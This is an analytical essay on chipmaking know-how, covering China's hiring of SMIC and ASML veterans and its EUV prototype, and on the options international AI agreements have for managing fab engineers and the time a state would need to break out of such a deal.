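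Low, Turner and Dean (2026) say in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that Liang and the engineers he brought with him turned SMIC into a global player. His colleagues probably mattered a great deal, because an etching specialist and a yield specialist who have worked together can bring some of their team's shared knowledge with them.

There is no way to know how SMIC would have done without him, since it also had state support and foreign lithography machines. Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV.

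The limits of hiring are easier to see. Experienced people helped SMIC get more out of its old machines, but they could not supply new ones. To make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, SMIC prints some layers in several separate exposures, which Gilli and colleagues say is expensive and raises the chance of defects. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and has since moved on to 2-nanometre ones, while China's most advanced production was still at 7 nanometres in June 2026.

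### Controls on people

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the movement of know-how as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at fabs in China, even if no American product was involved. The rule covered advanced memory chips as well as processors made with 16-nanometre or newer technology. Within days, American toolmakers pulled field engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker.

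YMTC kept producing, though the loss of field engineers may have slowed its expansion. The United States restricted machines and parts at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The rule also left a large gap, because it did not apply to Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese engineers living outside the United States and working for Chinese companies.

Employers have struggled to fill this gap. ASML requires its staff to sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them after they leave, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In 2019 ASML won $845 million in damages against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

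### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

The same article reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine for China by reverse-engineering the company's machines. They finished it in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, where it filled almost a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips.

China began a recruitment drive in 2019 that offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. Recruits from ASML included recently retired engineers born in China, who faced fewer professional constraints than current staff. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name, and then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, joined an institute in Shanghai, where his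 team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

Anonymous sources, at least two of whom knew the project well, told Reuters that building the machine would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge. The team also had parts from old ASML machines, components bought second-hand, and thousands of engineers in a network of companies and institutes that the Chinese electronics company Huawei coordinated. The prototype is good evidence that the veterans were useful, but we can't tell from it how many years they saved.

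Gilli and colleagues doubt that hiring can do much more. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, and each part has to work without its heat or vibration disturbing the others. No one person knows how to make the whole machine, so they argue that former employees can help with components and subsystems but cannot supply the knowledge spread across ASML and its suppliers. The Shenzhen team had done slightly better than this suggests by assembling a system that produced light. But its biggest weakness was the optics, which fits the argument well because ASML buys them from the German company Zeiss.

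In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still made no chips. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, whereas ASML's current machines use sources of several hundred watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the Langdao Silex source was three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One suggested that China might be publicising its prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls were pointless.

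China has made more progress with DUV. Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) that by July 2026 China had started producing its own immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type. James put China's output of lithography machines at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Stanciuc reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) that the leading Chinese model uses Zeiss lenses. So even with the older technology, Chinese engineers still relied on the lens makers' skill.

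Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ partly because they are for different milestones. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use. They judge the Shenzhen prototype to be about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML had in 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial production of 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

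This method assumes China will move at ASML's pace. China could be quicker, since ASML has already shown which approaches work. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip xenon. But Chinese suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another production step caused a bad wafer. Hired engineers help with both problems, but they cannot replace years of trial production in a working fab.

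### How quickly the knowledge dates

Chip processes change every two or three years, and each change makes some of an engineer's knowledge obsolete. Appleyard and colleagues report that 50 to 55 per cent of the steps in a new process were typically new. Multiplex Electronics tried to keep at least 70 per cent of its steps and equipment from one generation to the next.

If each new process replaced old and recent steps at the same rate, a typical company would use only about 9 to 13 per cent of the original steps after three generations, or six to nine years. A company that kept 70 per cent of its steps each time would still use about 34 per cent. These rough figures are based on practice in the 1990s, and the real loss is probably smaller because some basic steps last much longer than others. Engineers can also adapt what they know about an old step to a new one.

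General judgement seems to last longer than knowledge of particular settings. Liang could still help SMIC advance when he joined about eight years after leaving TSMC, though his time at Samsung had kept him up to date. ASML's retired engineers were useful in Shenzhen even though ASML had moved on to a newer generation of EUV machines, because a follower can use knowledge that is out of date at the leading company.

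The same is true of a fab that stops and later restarts its old process. Advances elsewhere wouldn't make the staff's knowledge of that process less useful, though they might make the fab's chips uncompetitive. The staff's main problem would be forgetting. The studies of fabs followed plants that kept running, so they don't show how fast staff would forget.

### Can data and AI hold what engineers know?

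A modern fab keeps far more records than a reactor built in the 1980s. Its machines log pressures, temperatures and faults for every wafer, and software links these logs to test results. An AI system can search years of this data for causes that a new engineer would miss. It can also keep old fault reports available after the people who wrote them have left. These records and tools probably make explicit some of what yield engineers know, particularly their memory of which patterns point to which machines.

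Long before current AI, in 2002, Weber recommended an internet-based toolkit for remote diagnosis and repair so that experts would not have to travel so often. In Shenzhen, a team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography parts while a camera films each desk. Staff who successfully reassemble a component receive a bonus. The films record hand movements that no manual would include, although a viewer might still need practice to repeat them.

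Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, discuss the same problem in chip design, where experienced engineers often know why a team made an exception to a rule or which workaround suits a particular process. Colleagues used to pick up some of this knowledge through reviews and debugging sessions, so it disappeared slowly. If AI agents do more of the work, it may be lost completely, because an agent cannot use knowledge that nobody wrote down. Lee and colleagues therefore want companies to turn what their engineers know into rules, specifications and acceptance tests that AI can read.

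Their evidence comes from design, which takes place almost entirely on computers. In a fab, some knowledge never enters a computer, such as how a warped hose feels. Sensors could capture more of it, but somebody would first have to know what to measure. An AI system can suggest the cause of a defect within minutes, but the fab may still have to process wafers for days or weeks to check it. Low and colleagues also expect AI to speed up software and simulation for lithography machines, but they expect physical experiments to keep limiting much of the work.

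Access to data is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements restrict access to most high-quality chip data, and that existing data are scattered across incompatible formats. A large chipmaker can train an AI system on its own records, but a newcomer has none. AI may therefore help an established company survive the loss of staff more than it helps a new one catch up.

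Explicit knowledge is also easier to steal. Low and colleagues say that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. If a fab put its engineers' diagnostic knowledge into a model, someone could steal a copy even if no engineer left. Younger engineers at the fab might also learn less. Lee and colleagues warn that designers who let AI solve their problems may never gain the experience to notice when it is wrong. The fab could then have fewer people able to correct its archive, even if the archive itself had improved.

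TSMC relies on visiting experts and ASML has a large field staff, which suggests that the tools have not yet replaced experienced people. That could change quickly as AI improves, probably sooner for finding faults in data than for repairing machines.

### Compared with nuclear staff

The table compares the knowledge of three groups, leaving aside the state of their plant and their government's wishes.

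| | Reactor operators | Centrifuge makers | Fab engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they see the result of a change | Usually at once, on instruments | When they spin the rotor | Hours for one step, months for a finished chip |
| Outside knowledge they rely on | Little, in North Korea's case | Some, mostly about materials | A great deal, from toolmakers and their suppliers |
| How quickly their knowledge dates | Hardly at all if the reactor stays the same | With each new model | About half the steps change with each new process |

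Fab engineers have most in common with centrifuge makers. Both must repeat very precise work thousands of times and can fail even with the drawings, as Iran's workshops did for years with their two-rotor centrifuge. China has parts of ASML's machines and some of the people who worked on them, but its prototype lithography machine has not yet produced any chips.

The warhead material Fogbank is a similar case. Los Alamos staff later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. Nobody had recognised that the impurity mattered, and modern cleaning removed it. Copy Exactly guards against this kind of mistake by keeping details whose purpose nobody knows, but Fogbank's makers no longer had a running plant to copy.

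A fab engineer probably takes less time to train than a weapons designer (about a year at Intel or ASML, compared with five years or more). But a fab needs many different specialists at once, and some of them work for other companies. North Korea could keep nearly everyone who knew how to run its reactor at a single site, whereas no chipmaker employs everyone whose knowledge it needs, and no country has all of those people.

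## What an AI agreement could do with chip-plant engineers

No international agreement limits the development of advanced AI or the production of AI chips, so no government has had to decide what chip engineers would do under one. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was still exploring how far the two countries could cooperate to verify each other's commitments.

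Researchers have nevertheless drafted possible agreements in some detail. They discuss fabs and AI researchers at length but specify almost nothing about what would happen to fab staff.

### Fabs in the draft agreements

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres.

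Chip production would continue under the agreement, but inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two leading governments could also cap annual output at a level that replaced ageing chips and allowed modest growth. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, a rapid move to prohibited production after a state leaves or violates an agreement.

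Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a country that "became a Party, built up an AI chip supply chain, and then withdrew". An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a fab can keep producing new ones for much longer. Their draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires the United States and China to agree on each transfer of equipment for making AI chips, after judging how likely the recipient is to withdraw. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment or disable it permanently.

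The withdrawal article has no clause on the engineers. They would stay where they were, much as Iraq kept thousands of nuclear specialists after losing its facilities in 1991.

The draft would restrict what engineers could learn while the agreement lasted. The coalition could ban research into better ways of fabricating AI chips and into more efficient designs, and members could not fund, supervise, teach or publish banned work. Fab engineers would then repeat an existing process for years. They would probably stay good at running it but lose practice at bringing a new one into production.

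Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also describe a more drastic plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think it is feasible because advanced fabs are few, expensive and fragile. They rate checking satellite images and electricity use as a technically ready way for rival governments to confirm a shutdown. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, so governments would have to act early for a moratorium to have a chance of delaying dangerous AI by decades. Barnett and colleagues want any halt to be reversible once AI is safe, but they do not discuss who would restart the fabs.

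*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Two would monitor where AI researchers work, but the comparison has no category for the employment of fab staff. Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing this. In a list of preparatory steps, they want governments to keep tacit knowledge, as well as chips, from "groups of concern". They do not explain what this would mean for an engineer who wanted to change jobs.

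### Staff as witnesses

The proposals mostly treat employees as sources of evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, five of the eight include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowing and interviews to work for many kinds of claim, including those about chip production.

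*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technical devices, and three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. One interviewee, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, explained why it would be hard to alter a chip secretly. A change to the mask, the master pattern for printing the chip, needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail, so many people in the company would normally know about it.

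The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for questioning chip-plant engineers, since it gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at a facility (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). The draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality clause that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It covers contractors and suppliers, which should include the toolmakers' field engineers. They could be particularly good witnesses because they work inside the fab but are paid by a foreign employer.

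Baker and colleagues accept that a government could evade these checks by involving only a small, vetted and closely watched group. Automation could also leave fewer people to question. They are discussing AI development, but the same would apply to a fab that needed fewer engineers.

Interviews are also better suited to finding a hidden production line than to measuring skill. An inspector could ask an engineer whether she had worked on AI chips in the past three years. It would be much harder to judge whether she could still find the cause of a sudden fall in yield.

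Governments would have to decide whether to monitor individuals or companies. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 staff at ten large chip and hardware companies, though they think only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They say governments could monitor chip engineers individually, but that watching the companies would be cheaper, because a small group could not build a fab on its own. This is a good argument about secret fabs, but it doesn't address a state that openly keeps a team together in other jobs, as Iran did with its weapons scientists.

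### When the engineers would matter

Fab staff affect breakout time only if the state needs new chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with a large stock of chips might break out quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain.

Engineers could matter more as the stock of working chips shrinks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state has a million AI chips, and its fabs can make 100,000 a month. If it breaks out of the agreement, it can use the million at once, but doubling that number takes ten months of full production. Now suppose production stopped years ago and only 200,000 old chips still work. Once the fabs are running well again, they can double the stock in two months. If the crew runs them at 0.3 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.1, each wafer of large chips yields only 5 working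 chips instead of 27, and doubling the stock takes almost eleven months.

Fab staff would therefore probably make little difference to breakout time under a short agreement. They could be decisive under one that stopped production for ten years, but by then many would have retired or lost practice.

New chips also change how long governments have to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. In this example, voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained once a country has less than 6.89 months to respond, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost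 of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start.

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. But the response time shrinks because computing power grows, so it should shrink more slowly if fabs make fewer AI chips. A production cap could do this without anyone losing a job.

### Five options compared

The entries in the table are inferences from how fabs work and from the nuclear cases, because no government has tried any of these options on a chip industry.

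| Option | What a return to large-scale AI-chip production would wait for | What inspectors could check | Who would pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fabs running under monitoring | Extra wafers to pass through the fab | Designs, output and shipments | Chipmakers, through lost sales |
| Stop fabs but keep staff on standby | Restarting machines and recovering yields | Whether the fab is idle, and perhaps its payroll | Governments |
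| Move staff to permitted chips | New masks, memory and packaging | Designs and shipments | Chipmakers and their AI customers |
| Disperse teams or use multinational employers | Reassembling teams and recovering yields | Employers and places of work | Engineers, and governments that compensate them |
| End production and let skills lapse | New machines and newly trained people | Removal or destruction of machines | Engineers and buyers of advanced chips |

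### Keeping the fabs running

Monitored production gives the shortest breakout time of the five, because the machines and crew stay ready. A cap on output does not remove spare capacity. A fab running at a fifth of capacity with a full crew could in principle make five times as many chips, and the extra ones would be ready within months. The agreement would therefore have to limit machines as well as output.

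Inspectors would have the best access under this option, but they would need to understand yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Suppose 27 of the 60 chips on a wafer work, but the company declares only 20. It could then divert the other seven, about a quarter of its working chips, without any wafers going missing. An experienced yield engineer could judge whether 20 was believable by comparing it with the fab's defect data, which an accountant would struggle to do. An agreement could therefore employ some chip engineers as inspectors, which would also give a few of them a reason to support it.

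In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique protects chip production well enough against tampering. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral third parties and strictest for the most critical chips. Chipmakers would probably prefer neutral inspectors too, since an inspector from a rival country could learn a great deal about their process.

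This option interferes least with employment. Engineers could keep their jobs or leave them, and phone and computer makers could still get their chips.

### Paying people to wait

A fab whose staff were on standby could not resume as quickly as one that was still producing. Its engineers would have to restart and test the machines, then reduce defects again before the fab could make large chips in useful numbers. The delay might be several months or more than a year, but the studies of working fabs give no figure for it.

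Keeping engineers in practice would make a fab's shutdown harder to verify. Satellites and electricity meters can confirm that a fab is completely idle, but the staff of an idle fab lose practice, as American nuclear testers did after 1992. Processing test wafers every month would better preserve their skills, but the fab would then use power and materials, and outsiders could no longer confirm the shutdown from a distance.

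Keeping 20,000 engineers at an assumed $100,000 each would also cost $2 billion a year, more than twice the total that the science centre in Moscow had granted to projects by about 2010. Chipmakers without sales would not pay this for long unless they expected to reopen soon.

The agreement's length would affect that expectation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. He warns that AI developers who expected a deal to expire could use the time beforehand to prepare. Chipmakers might also prepare, by keeping their best engineers at their own expense, but they would have little reason to if the restrictions had no end date.

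Most governments could not force the engineers to stay. Retention bonuses would help, but ambitious people might still leave a job with nothing to produce, and few graduates would join. Standby would also be wasteful if the fab made other products. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. Some AI-chip processes also produce smartphone chips, so closing such a fab could cause shortages in industries unrelated to AI.

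### Moving engineers to permitted chips

Engineers who make AI chips could easily be redirected to phone chips because the work overlaps. Most could stay at the same machines and make different products. That overlap also means redirection would preserve far more of the prohibited skill than the grants to Soviet weapons scientists did. A government that wanted AI chips again could bring back the old masks and have its first wafers within months.

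Engineers who made only small chips might lose some of their ability to make large ones. Small phone chips still give good yields at defect densities that would ruin most large AI processors, so the engineers would have less reason to remove the last defects and might get poor yields when they returned to large chips. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, and a form of advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Phone chips mostly need neither. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging. An agreement could stop these two steps and let the processor fabs keep running. Fewer engineers would have to change jobs, and a breakout would have to wait for memory production and packaging to restart.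 The delay might be modest, since the memory companies would still employ people who make similar chips.

Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large memory and their circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The line between AI chips and other chips would become harder to enforce if companies built ever more powerful AI circuits into phones or games consoles. The engineers would keep their salaries, and companies that had planned to sell or use AI chips would bear most of the cost.

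### Dispersal and multinational employers

Breaking up teams would delay a restart, but people can regroup. If the machines were intact and the engineers had found similar work elsewhere, a government with enough money might reassemble a useful team within a year or two. This is a guess based on how quickly Chinese companies and institutes recruited experienced engineers.

Dispersal of the engineers could also spread chipmaking to more countries. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can track new AI chips because so few plants make them, and that this would become much harder if production spread. He also warns that AI researchers could escape interviews by moving to countries that refused to cooperate. Chip engineers could do the same, and a country outside the agreement would have a strong reason to hire them.

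A multinational employer might avoid some of this. The United States, China and other members could jointly own a fab company and staff each shift with people from several countries. A government that seized its local plant would lose the foreign staff, who would probably also notice unusual orders early. But the foreign staff would learn the process and could take that knowledge home. TSMC and its rivals would resist sharing their trade secrets, and the owners would have to agree on who could order the plant to stop.

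Dispersing engineers under an agreement would depend on their consent, unlike the killings of Iran's scientists. Forbidding former colleagues to work together in their own country would restrict their freedom far more than the American licence rule for work in Chinese fabs does, and courts in many countries would probably reject it. Governments could offer engineers money to move, but inspectors could check only where they worked, not whom they advised outside work.

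### Letting the skills go

Ending advanced production and scrapping the machines gives the longest breakout time. Inspectors could watch the machinery being removed or destroyed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a plant would no longer need monitoring once its closure had been satisfactorily overseen.

Skills would disappear more slowly than machines. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre processes or better, so many engineers could still find work on older chips for cars or appliances. They would keep general skills, such as controlling films and tracing defects, but forget how to run a particular advanced process. AI systems trained on a fab's records might preserve some of that process knowledge, so an agreement that ignored the records would probably delay a restart by less than intended.

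Closing the plants would threaten many jobs. Scher and colleagues count 84,000 employees at TSMC alone. Buyers of phones, computers and medical equipment would have to use older chips. If governments later decided that AI was safe, they would have to rebuild the industry, perhaps without anyone who had run it before. Engineers dismissed without support would also be the easiest people for a country outside the agreement to recruit.

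### A state with its own chip industry

No country can yet supply everything an advanced fab needs, though China is trying to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the leverage governments get from today's concentrated chip industry could erode between about 2032 and 2036, as new fabs open in countries under export controls and AI training spreads over many sites.

A state that had reached this point could undo most of the five options on its own. Its toolmakers could replace scrapped machines, and its government could quietly keep a dismissed team together in universities or other companies. Dispersal or closure would have to include the people who make lithography machines and lenses, as well as the fab staff, to delay the state for long. Inspectors would need the government's permission to interview any of these people.

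Monitored production is probably the safest choice for such a state, even though it leaves the workforce at full strength. Inspectors would be in the plants every day and could notice a sudden increase in output. If the plants closed, inspectors would have to keep track of thousands of former employees instead.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI under terms that keep it permanently in second place. A ban on improving fabrication could look like such terms, because China's best production process is well behind TSMC's. Chinese negotiators might accept equal caps on total computing power more easily than a rule that froze each country's process. But equal caps would let China's engineers keep learning until they caught up, which would shorten China's breakout time.

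### A state that depends on foreign engineers

Most places with advanced fabs depend on foreign toolmakers. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC needs ASML's machines and service to do it. Taiwan's diplomatic status would complicate its membership in an agreement, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, which could serve as a model.

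At a chip plant, an agreement could control the service engineers and leave the local workforce alone. The engineers would keep maintaining the machines as long as the plant complied. If the state broke out of the agreement, they would leave, and the toolmaker would stop sending parts and software. Records of service visits and deliveries would also help inspectors check how heavily the plant was using its machines. This arrangement would cost little, and nobody would have to give up a career.

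If the engineers were withdrawn, a fab would keep running at first, as YMTC did in 2022. Its machines would run until they developed a fault that local engineers could not fix or needed a part that the fab did not have.

The state could also shorten the delay by storing parts and training its own repair crews, much as Iran learned to make centrifuge components under sanctions. Limits on spare parts would help prevent this, since inspectors can count parts more easily than they can judge what local technicians have learned by watching foreign ones.

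Scrapping the machines would have a more lasting effect here than in a self-sufficient state, because even a complete and well-practised crew could not replace an EUV machine without foreign suppliers. Keeping the crew together or dispersing it would then make little difference for years.

Under a service agreement, governments would also have to trust whoever could order the engineers to leave, so a joint body, rather than the toolmaker's own government, would probably have to make that decision. The host state might refuse to let the engineers go, and toolmakers would have to consider that risk before sending anyone.

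### Preserving the ability to restart

Some governments might accept limits more readily if they knew they could resume production when another side cheated. North Korea seems to have reasoned this way when it disabled Yongbyon. Finke makes a related point about treaties in general. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, so they will probably prefer a deal with a plausible way out. A deal that leaves them too little freedom also makes violations more likely.

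The threat to restart can also deter cheating. In Gan's model, a government that discovers the other side's secret advance early enough resumes its own AI development. The other side knows this, so it has less reason to cheat. On this view, keeping skilled staff in reserve helps to sustain the agreement.

An obvious objection is that every member would keep the same ability to restart quickly, including one that planned to cheat. That state could choose when to restart and prepare in advance, while the others would lose time working out what had happened and deciding what to do. If all of them could restart in six months instead of three years, there would be less time for diplomacy.

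The case against keeping fab engineers on standby is stronger than the case for it, at least in an agreement's early years. A country with about seven months to respond, the minimum in Gan's example, could hardly restart an idle fab, recover its yields and install enough new chips in time. It would have to respond with the chips it already had, so AI researchers and working data centres would be a more useful reserve than a standby fab crew.

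The balance could change in a long agreement, or in one that allowed governments to destroy chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". If both sides lost their chips when the deal collapsed, the side with better fabs and crews could recover first. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to retain its own engineers and to worry about the other side's.

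Fabs are harder to hide than AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, and restarting a large plant would show up in its power use and deliveries. Other governments would probably notice the restart before the plant produced any chips. Preserving know-how is therefore less dangerous if all sides keep similar crews in known plants with inspectors inside. Monitored production at a low, equal cap would meet these conditions better than private standby teams.

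A longer notice period for withdrawal would make retained engineers more useful to the countries that stayed in the agreement, provided that the state leaving it actually gave notice. Finke recommends four months, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A fab restarted when notice was given might not finish a single useful batch of chips in that time. With the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose, the remaining members' experienced crews could be producing chips again before the withdrawing state was free of its obligations.
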